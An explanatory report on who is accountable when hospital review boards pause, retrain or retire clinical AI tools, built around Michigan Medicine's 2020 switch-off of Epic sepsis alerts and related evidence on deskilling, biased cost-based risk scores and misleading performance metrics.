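# Who is accountable when a review board removes or retrains an AI system used by vulnerable patients

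## What a clinical AI review board is and what it can decide

A clinical AI review board is a committee or team that decides, or advises others on, whether an AI system already in use with patients should be kept, changed or removed. Hospitals, health agencies and health software companies have such boards, though few call them by that name. The systems may be statistical formulas that estimate a patient's risk, machine learning models that find patterns in scans or records, or chatbots.

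Suppose a hospital runs software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of the warnings are false, so the hospital's AI committee turns the software off. Over the next month, nurses recognise several cases late, and two patients die. Nobody can say for certain whether the software would have caught those cases. The committee relied on the accuracy figures it had. The company that built the software took no part in the decision, the chief executive learned of it afterwards, and the nurses had no vote. Who has to explain the decision to the families?

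Leaving the software on would not have solved the problem, because nurses who respond to false alarms have less time for other patients. Changing it can also help some patients and harm others, since a new version might detect more sepsis overall but less among people on dialysis. The risks are greatest for vulnerable patients, meaning those whose illness, age, disability, crisis or lack of alternatives makes them less able than most to notice a bad decision, contest it or make up for it. A sedated patient in intensive care, for example, cannot ask why no alarm went off.

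### Kinds of board and their options

The most familiar kind of board is a hospital committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) gives an inside account of the one at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The committee's members come from clinical practice, data science, IT, hospital operations and ethics. They set general principles, commission a sub-committee for each application, and report to the existing clinical and informatics leadership. Michigan Medicine has the same kind of committee, which turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020.

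A national advisory group, usually made up of specialists, recommends changes to a formula that every hospital in a country follows, such as one that ranks patients for donor organs, and another body decides whether to adopt them. A government agency that runs its own hospitals may divide the decision among several offices instead of having a single board. In a company, a safety or product team that answers to management can change a chatbot for all its users on the same day without asking any hospital.

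For the sepsis software, a board would have roughly these options:

- Keep it as it is and go on watching it.
- Change the alert threshold, the risk score at which a warning goes out. A higher threshold brings fewer false alarms and more missed cases.
- Restrict it, say to the emergency department.
- Pause it while someone investigates.
- Retrain it, which means fitting the model again to newer data, to different inputs or to a different target (death within a week, for example, in place of a diagnosis of sepsis).
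- Retire it for good.

Pausing and retiring an AI system are both forms of removal. A paused system protects patients no more than a retired one does, even though a pause sounds provisional to a committee. Raising the alert threshold, which looks milder than either, also removes that protection for patients whose scores now fall just short of an alert.

### Accountability, liability and responsibility

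Suppose the committee pauses the alerts and asks the head nurse to have staff check every patient by hand on each shift. She forgets to arrange checks for the night shift, and a patient dies. She was responsible for arranging the checks because the committee gave her that task. The committee's chair is accountable if the hospital's directors can make him explain why he relied on hand checks, and can remove him if the explanation is poor. The hospital is liable if a court can make it compensate the family.

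Legal liability, an explanation of the decision and professional consequences can easily occur without one another. A hospital can pay a settlement even if nobody on the committee ever explains the decision, and a chair can lose his post even if no court finds fault. In the United States, negligence law bears on liability, while accreditation guidance covers how a hospital should organise its oversight.

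Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the phrase "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system, or where the assignment exists only on paper. A hospital may still face full legal liability for a tool that no one inside it has the job of monitoring.

There is some evidence that confusion about accountability occurs in practice. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, includes a case in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), yet it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* did not know whether the clinician, the hospital,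 the developer or the regulator would be accountable for harm. They thought someone was still responsible when AI was used, but that it was harder to tell who. These interviews show what staff believe, which may differ from what a court would hold, but a nurse who does not know who is accountable for a tool also does not know whom to tell when it goes wrong.

### Who can switch a tool off

The chain of people involved begins with the developer, which builds the AI system or places it on the market. The deployer is the hospital, agency or company that uses the system with patients. The deployer usually has a committee that reviews the system and reports to an executive. The clinicians who see the system's output are next, followed by the patient.

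When software runs inside a hospital's own record system, the deployer usually has the power to switch it off. The committee or an executive decides, and IT staff carry out the decision. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) likewise holds the institution responsible for authorising and overseeing the tool locally, though vendors may supply documentation and updates. But when a chatbot runs on a company's servers, the developer can end the service, and a clinic that recommended it may find out at the same time as its patients.

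Clinicians can disregard an AI warning about the patient in front of them, but they cannot normally turn the warnings off for the ward. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, stressed this lack of control in a 2026 issue brief. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA has an obvious interest in spreading liability beyond its members, but it is right about control. It makes little sense to hold a doctor accountable for keeping or removing a tool when she had no power over either decision.

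Patients are the worst placed to notice harm from a clinical AI tool. In ordinary care they and their families are often the first to notice harm, but these tools are largely invisible to them, as Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems*. Removing a tool makes harm even harder to notice, because a patient may see the consequences of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary blood test, but sees nothing when the alarm no longer exists.

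### The figures a board looks at

Boards mostly judge a risk model by a few standard measures, which can be explained with an example of ten invented patients. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and doctors later establish who had it.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
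| Sepsis | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

With the alert threshold at 50, the model flags patients A to E. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, is three of four, or 75%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have or later develop the condition, is three of five, or 60%. If the board lowers the threshold to 20, the model flags A to H. Sensitivity rises to 100% because the model now flags patient H, and positive predictive value falls to 50%.

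The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Four patients here have sepsis and six do not, which makes 24 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. This calculation doesn't use the threshold, so a board cannot use the AUC alone to decide where to set the threshold or to work out how many false alarms its nurses will get.

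Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the patients it is now used for. The hospital may have changed its laboratory equipment, or sepsis may be rarer on the new ward. Suppose the ward has 100 patients, four of them with sepsis, and at a threshold of 50 the model still flags three-quarters of patients with sepsis and a third of those without. It flags three patients correctly and 32 wrongly. Sensitivity is still 75%, but positive predictive value has dropped from 60% to about 9%. Ngwu warns of the same effect when a threshold chosen at a specialist referral hospital is used in primary care, where fewer patients have the disease.

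All these figures measure how well the model sorts patients. Whether patients benefit depends on what staff would have noticed without it, how quickly they act on its alerts, and whether an effective treatment exists. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 5, 2025, and found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. A board that removes a tool will therefore seldom know how much it was helping patients.

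### What is known of practice

Four years ago, Liao and colleagues reported that their committee at UW Health had made ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications. The non-deployment was a tool that performed too poorly in testing to reach patients. In other cases the health system replaced a working model with a better one, which might use a different algorithm, predict a different outcome or be a retrained version of the old model.

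UW Health uses "retirement" only for removing a tool that the hospital no longer needs, not for removing one because of errors or poor performance. One retired model predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. Patient numbers then grew, and the hospital added doctors to every day's schedule, so it no longer needed the prediction.

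Liao and colleagues take these replacements and retirements as proof that their monitoring worked, and the changes do show that somebody was paying attention after launch. But the retired tools were performing properly and had stopped being useful, so dropping them should have done patients little harm. The UW Health figures include no example of a harder case, in which a tool fails some patients while others depend on it. The committee's members also acknowledged that they may never hear of AI that a vendor embeds in a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm.

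More recent examples come mostly from executives talking about their own organisations. The American Hospital Association collected several at its 2026 leadership summit. Its *Avoiding Missteps* reports that a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals and tracks 260 active AI tools, has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The committee also dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, during a contract renegotiation because the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data. However, turning down a proposal is easier than withdrawing a tool that staff already rely on, and the dispute over the scribe concerned data, not harm to patients. Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive wrote accountability for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, which at least puts the subject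 before people who can impose consequences.

Most US hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half check them for bias, according to Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Joyce and colleagues, who drew on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, write that clear accountability for each individual tool is "often lacking in practice". According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), there is plenty of theory about governing deployed clinical AI but there are few empirical implementations. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, cites a review of 12 studies, none of which described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. He does not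 identify the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal, and the finding should not be relied on until they can.

### Named owners and preset triggers

Several proposals from 2026 would settle in advance who acts and when. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals deploy a tool only after writing down who is responsible at each stage, including who can suspend it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* calls for named clinical and technical owners, with predefined triggers for recalibration, suspension or retirement. (Recalibration adjusts a model's risk estimates to match how often the condition occurs.) Joyce and colleagues report that Duke Health already assigns two such owners to each tool. It also adds a marker for AI to its ordinary safety reports, so that a specialist reviewer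 joins the investigation when a tool may have contributed to an incident. One of the three authors works in the Duke programme, and they describe how it should run but don't report whether it has reduced harm to patients.

Ngwu's list of triggers is the fullest and includes a material loss of calibration, unacceptable differences between patient groups, a heavier burden of false positives, clinically important missed cases, and major changes in the data or software. In Ngwu's view, governance works only when someone has both the information and the authority to act.

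A preset trigger takes some of the decision away from people who by then have reasons to delay, such as a contract, a reputation or a year's work on the project. It also helps outsiders hold the board to account. If the rule was to pause the alerts once positive predictive value stayed below 15% for two months, and the board waited six, the directors can ask why. But terms like "material" and "unacceptable" can't be enforced until a hospital puts numbers on them, and Ngwu leaves the numbers to each institution. That is reasonable, since a tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how many nurses there are to answer them, though it also allows the board to write itself a lenient rule.

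A second difficulty is that the triggers on Ngwu's list all concern harm from a tool in use, not what happens to patients after it is removed. Joyce and colleagues come closer by asking for a substitute workflow, ready before launch, for when a tool goes offline. In the sepsis example, that would be the hand checks, with enough staff to do them at night. Someone has to be responsible for that plan too, and an owner whose job covers only the software may stop paying attention once it is switched off.

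## Michigan Medicine turns off its sepsis alerts, 2020

In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, turned off the alerts that warned staff of possible sepsis. The alerts came from a statistical risk model used at hundreds of American hospitals. Karandeep Singh, who was chairing the committee by 2021, also researches clinical AI and has co-written several studies of this model. As a result, the case is much better documented than most, but most of the evidence comes from people at or close to the hospital that made the decision.

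Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage the patient's own organs, so doctors need to treat it quickly with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment, and an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing, though they can be sure afterwards.

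### How the model scores a patient

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the total into an estimated risk of sepsis. Epic fitted it to pooled records from three health care organisations, which did not include Michigan Medicine.

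The model gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh describes the score as the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan Medicine sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that its operations committee chose that threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

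A threshold as low as 6 reflects a judgement that missing sepsis is far worse than checking a patient who doesn't have it. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital had therefore accepted many false alarms from the start, and it needed enough nurses to answer them.

### The decision of April 2020

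When the first COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses reported that the number of alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable", as Singh later put it. The hospital turned the alerts off three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes the committee's decision to dataset shift. Before the pandemic, a fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 then filled the wards with patients whose fevers came from the virus, but the model still treated fever as it had before and produced alerts that the letter calls "spurious".

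Published accounts differ on what the committee did. In the letter, the hospital "deactivated" the model and the committee chose to "decommission its use", which sounds like retirement. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), including Singh again, write in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the university "paused" the alerts. Later events fit "paused" better. When the 24-hospital study came out in November 2021, Singh spoke of the threshold of 6 in the present tense, and the same version of the model was sending live alerts at Michigan Medicine until the hospital replaced it in 2024.

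Whether the stop is called a retirement or a pause affects what the committee has to answer for. It must explain the decision to stop in either case, but after a pause somebody must also decide when to switch the tool back on, and on what evidence. The published accounts describe the stop in some detail but don't record who restarted the alerts, when, or what had changed.

### More alerts from fewer patients

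Wong and his co-authors checked whether the nurses were right. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the data by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
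| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, yet alerts rose by 43%. Sending home the healthier patients would by itself raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, from the model flagging COVID-19 as sepsis, or from both.

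The study cannot separate these explanations because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They point out that more than a quarter of patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so some alerts may have identified patients who were deteriorating. The study confirms what the nurses said about the number of alerts, but it doesn't establish that the additional ones were false. The committee did not have these results in April 2020.

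### Was the model any good before the pandemic?

A separate study by Michigan researchers, published in 2021, externally validated the model by testing it on patients other than those the developer had used. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the researchers' own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. According to a summary by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

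Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and timed onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

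Measured accuracy can also fall because a model works and staff act on its warnings, but this effect would have to be very large to explain a sensitivity of 33%. Some other hospitals have had better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where patients were more vulnerable, with higher rates of sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses.

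In Michigan's own validation, which used only data from before COVID-19, the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases in 2019. The alerts stayed on until there were too many to tolerate. Dataset shift may well explain why April 2020 was worse than February, but it cannot explain the poor performance in 2019.

### Whether the model copied the clinicians

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so the doctor's order could raise the patient's score and set off an alert. That alert would be correct but useless to the doctor, who already suspected sepsis.

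Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy arose this way. They used data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They measured the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
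| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient in the hospital. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of poor circulation) before the patient met the official definition of sepsis.

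Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, said the team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The finding does not prove this, because scores from early in a stay also rest on fewer test results, which would lower accuracy even if the model had not relied on clinicians' suspicions. Kamran and colleagues ran further analyses to adjust for this.

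In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published findings that it improved patients' outcomes. This is a fair point, because outcomes matter more than an AUC, and an alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis may still help a nurse who hasn't heard. But those results come from other hospitals with other ways of responding to alerts, so we can't tell from them whether patients in Michigan were better off with or without the alerts.

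### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different method, gradient-boosted trees, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

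The researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92. The Michigan data run from November 2024 to March 2025. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, with Michigan's AUC falling only to 0.80.

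The nurses' original complaint is harder to fix. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value at Michigan was 13%, almost the same as the 12% in the old validation. Based on the published sensitivity and specificity, about 19% of patients there would trigger an alert, compared with 18% before. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new version would help patients by finding nearly twice as many sepsis cases, while staff would still have to answer about the same number of alerts.

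The new version also cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour with no blood count available, and the researchers had to exclude them.

### What happened to patients after the switch-off

The committee based its decision on nurses' reports of alert burden. That was reasonable in the circumstances. Staff had little time, and a study would have taken months. Figures from 24 hospitals later supported the nurses' account of alert volume.

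The published record contains no account of what happened to the patients. Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study includes data on deaths, late diagnoses or delays in antibiotics at Michigan Medicine after the alerts stopped, and Wong and colleagues did not design the 2026 validation to measure outcomes such as mortality.

Over the ten and a half months of the earlier validation, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. As a rough estimate, an alert might have made a difference for about 17 patients a month. Some of them might have gained nothing, because a nurse with dozens of alerts may not act on the right one. Still, 17 patients a month is enough to be worth following up.

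A follow-up would have been difficult but possible. Kamran and colleagues had scores for admissions up to December 2020, so the hospital could have identified patients who scored 6 or more while the alerts were off and checked how quickly they received antibiotics. The pandemic would have made any comparison with earlier months less reliable.

### The committee's charter

Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets out how the committee works today, which may differ from how it worked in 2020. Nine units have a vote: physician informatics, nursing informatics, pathology informatics, radiology informatics, the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, IT, and quality. At least six must attend for a vote, and an AI tool needs the unanimous approval of the voting members present.

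Patients have no vote on the committee, and its charter lists no patient or relative as a member. The committee invites the Office of Patient Experience as a "consulting guest" when needed, along with the hospital's lawyers and compliance staff.

The committee reports to an IT operations committee on decisions that need money or staff, and an IT steering committee oversees both. The charter provides for replacing members who miss four meetings in a year, but sets no consequence for decisions that turn out badly for patients. Other hospital rules may set one, and negligence law applies regardless of the charter.

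The committee's procedures cover only the adoption of tools. It can "endorse or defer" a proposal, and a new model runs in the background for six months before the committee decides whether staff should see its output. It has no procedure for pausing, withdrawing or restarting a tool. It is therefore unclear whether removal needs a unanimous vote, which would let one member keep a failing tool in use, or whether the chairs could act alone. The charter also gives ward nurses no route for reporting problems, though Finlayson and colleagues recommend one, with feedback to whoever raised the concern.

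### What removal can cost: evidence from colonoscopy

Taking a tool away may do more than remove its warnings if staff have become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Machine learning software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for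 the drop 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

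One of the study's own figures supports the sceptics, because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. But it could equally mean that the patients or the pace of work had changed for everyone.

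In a published reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the task, which becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets their unaided skills lapse. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish team replied that its work was hypothesis-generating.

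A Norwegian trial comes closer to what a review board does, because the doctors lost access to the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. Among experienced doctors, the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 mm hardly changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate. The trial therefore found no loss of the less experienced doctors' own skill, but some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

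Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone. If so, the weeks just after a removal would be the riskiest, and a board could plan extra checks for that period.

None of this applies directly to sepsis, because staff in Michigan had usually begun tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria. They probably stood to lose little skill by relying on the alerts in 2020. But dependence can grow. Wong and colleagues did not run both versions of the sepsis model silently before letting either send alerts, and the reason they gave was that the hospitals depended on these models for clinical care. Those hospitals included Michigan Medicine, which had managed without its alerts in the spring of 2020.

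## Three ways performance figures can mislead a review

Michigan Medicine's committee turned off its sepsis alerts based on its nurses' reports, before there was time for a study. A board that waits for performance figures can also make mistakes. The model may predict something other than what patients need, or the board may judge it by a measure that hides its errors. Staff may also act on a warning and prevent the harm it predicted, which makes the warning look false. The examples here are all risk models, some plain statistical formulas and some built with machine learning.

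### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial risk scores to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools are used to score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools.

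They examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients forward for a programme of extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

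The fault arose because the developer had trained the model to predict a patient's health care costs over the next year as a stand-in for need. The health system spends about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, to doctors' attitudes, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underrate Black patients' illness. The model did not use race as an input, so a check for that alone, whether under an anti-discrimination rule or a hospital's own policy, would have found nothing.

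This score would have passed an ordinary accuracy review because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries also judged tools by how well they predicted cost when it compared the ten most widely used, including this one.

To see how many places the gap affected, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Real retraining achieved less than this ideal. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the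 highest scores.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the new model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors' discretion had raised the share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had filled the places at random from patients with the same scores.

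The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis. The developer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the developer without pay, hoping to put the improvements into a future version.

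The developer responded well, but nobody had obliged it to respond. The article names neither the company nor the hospital, and it records no explanation to the patients who had missed out on a place. Agyei uses the case, among others, to examine the "accountability vacuum". The hospital was also partly responsible for the error, because it had chosen to allocate places by predicted cost. Its board could have asked what the score predicted, even without the researchers' data.

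A board can ask the same question about the NHS formula for allocating donor livers, which counts survival only up to five years, or about ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### A good AUC and mostly wrong flags

A model with a sensible target can still pass review if the board looks at the wrong measure. *AI Monitoring*, from the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital, so that staff could step in early. Its AUC was above the usual standard. But when the oversight committee asked how often a high-risk flag was correct, it learned that most were wrong. IHI warns that if only one or two of ten flagged patients are readmitted, staff will soon ignore the flags. *AI Monitoring* gives no exact figures for the model and doesn't say whether the committee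 kept it.

The two results are compatible because positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is, and the AUC does not. If a model has an AUC of 0.80, one in five of its flags might be correct at a hospital where 5% of patients return within a month, and more than half might be correct at a hospital where 20% do.

A low positive predictive value does not by itself justify removing a system, because a false alarm may do very little harm. If the benefit of acting on a correct flag is nine times the harm of acting on a wrong one, the flags are worth acting on as long as more than one in ten is correct. Flags that prompt a phone call from a nurse might meet that ratio, but flags that lead to unnecessary hospital stays would not.

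Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of alarms grows. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that staff accept fewer alerts when alerts repeat, and that sorting alerts before they reach doctors can move the work to somebody else. It describes a model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time while false positives rose. A board that watched only the AUC could miss this change.

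### When treatment makes a model look worse

Positive predictive value can fall because a tool is working. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations, which lowers the measured value from 40% to 20%.

| | If nobody acts on the flags | If staff treat flagged patients |
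|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |

Both measures are worse, even though the model is unchanged and 40 patients have been spared deterioration. Those 40 are counted as false alarms in the hospital's records because they did not deteriorate. Nobody can tell them apart from the 120 flagged patients who were never going to deteriorate.

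If the board had a rule to pause the tool whenever its positive predictive value fell below 25%, the board would now pause it. Deteriorations would rise from 60 back to 100, unless staff noticed some of those patients without the tool. If the model kept running in the background, with nobody seeing its output, its positive predictive value would return to 40%, and the board might conclude that the fault had cleared up.

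A useless tool can produce the same figures. Suppose that only 60 of the 1,000 patients would have deteriorated, that the model flags 200 people including 40 of those 60, and that treatment prevents nothing. Positive predictive value is again 20% and sensitivity 67%. The board cannot tell from these records alone whether removing the tool would harm 40 patients or none. A developer could also defend a poor model by claiming that it had prevented 40 deteriorations when it had prevented none.

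Simple arithmetic can sometimes test that defence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that successful treatment may help explain results such as the poor validation of Michigan's sepsis model. That model flagged 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. For its real sensitivity to have been even 60%, it would have had to flag about 2,560 patients who were developing sepsis, and staff would have had to prevent two-thirds of those cases because of the alerts. That is hard to believe of a hospital where staff had usually begun tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

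### What a retrained model learns

Retraining a model on the same misleading records can make it worse. In the example, 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorated, so a retrained model would estimate the risk for such patients at 20%, although it is 40% without treatment. If the hospital sends alerts at a risk of 30%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts, and 80 of them would deteriorate. The next batch of records would show the 40% risk again, and retraining on those records would bring the alerts back.

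Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 paper that called such models "victims of their own success". They proposed modelling the treatment together with the outcome. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year, in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, that this was not enough. In their view, a model that prompts treatment should estimate what would happen to the patient without that treatment. Otherwise high-risk patients look low-risk, because doctors successfully treated people like them in the past.

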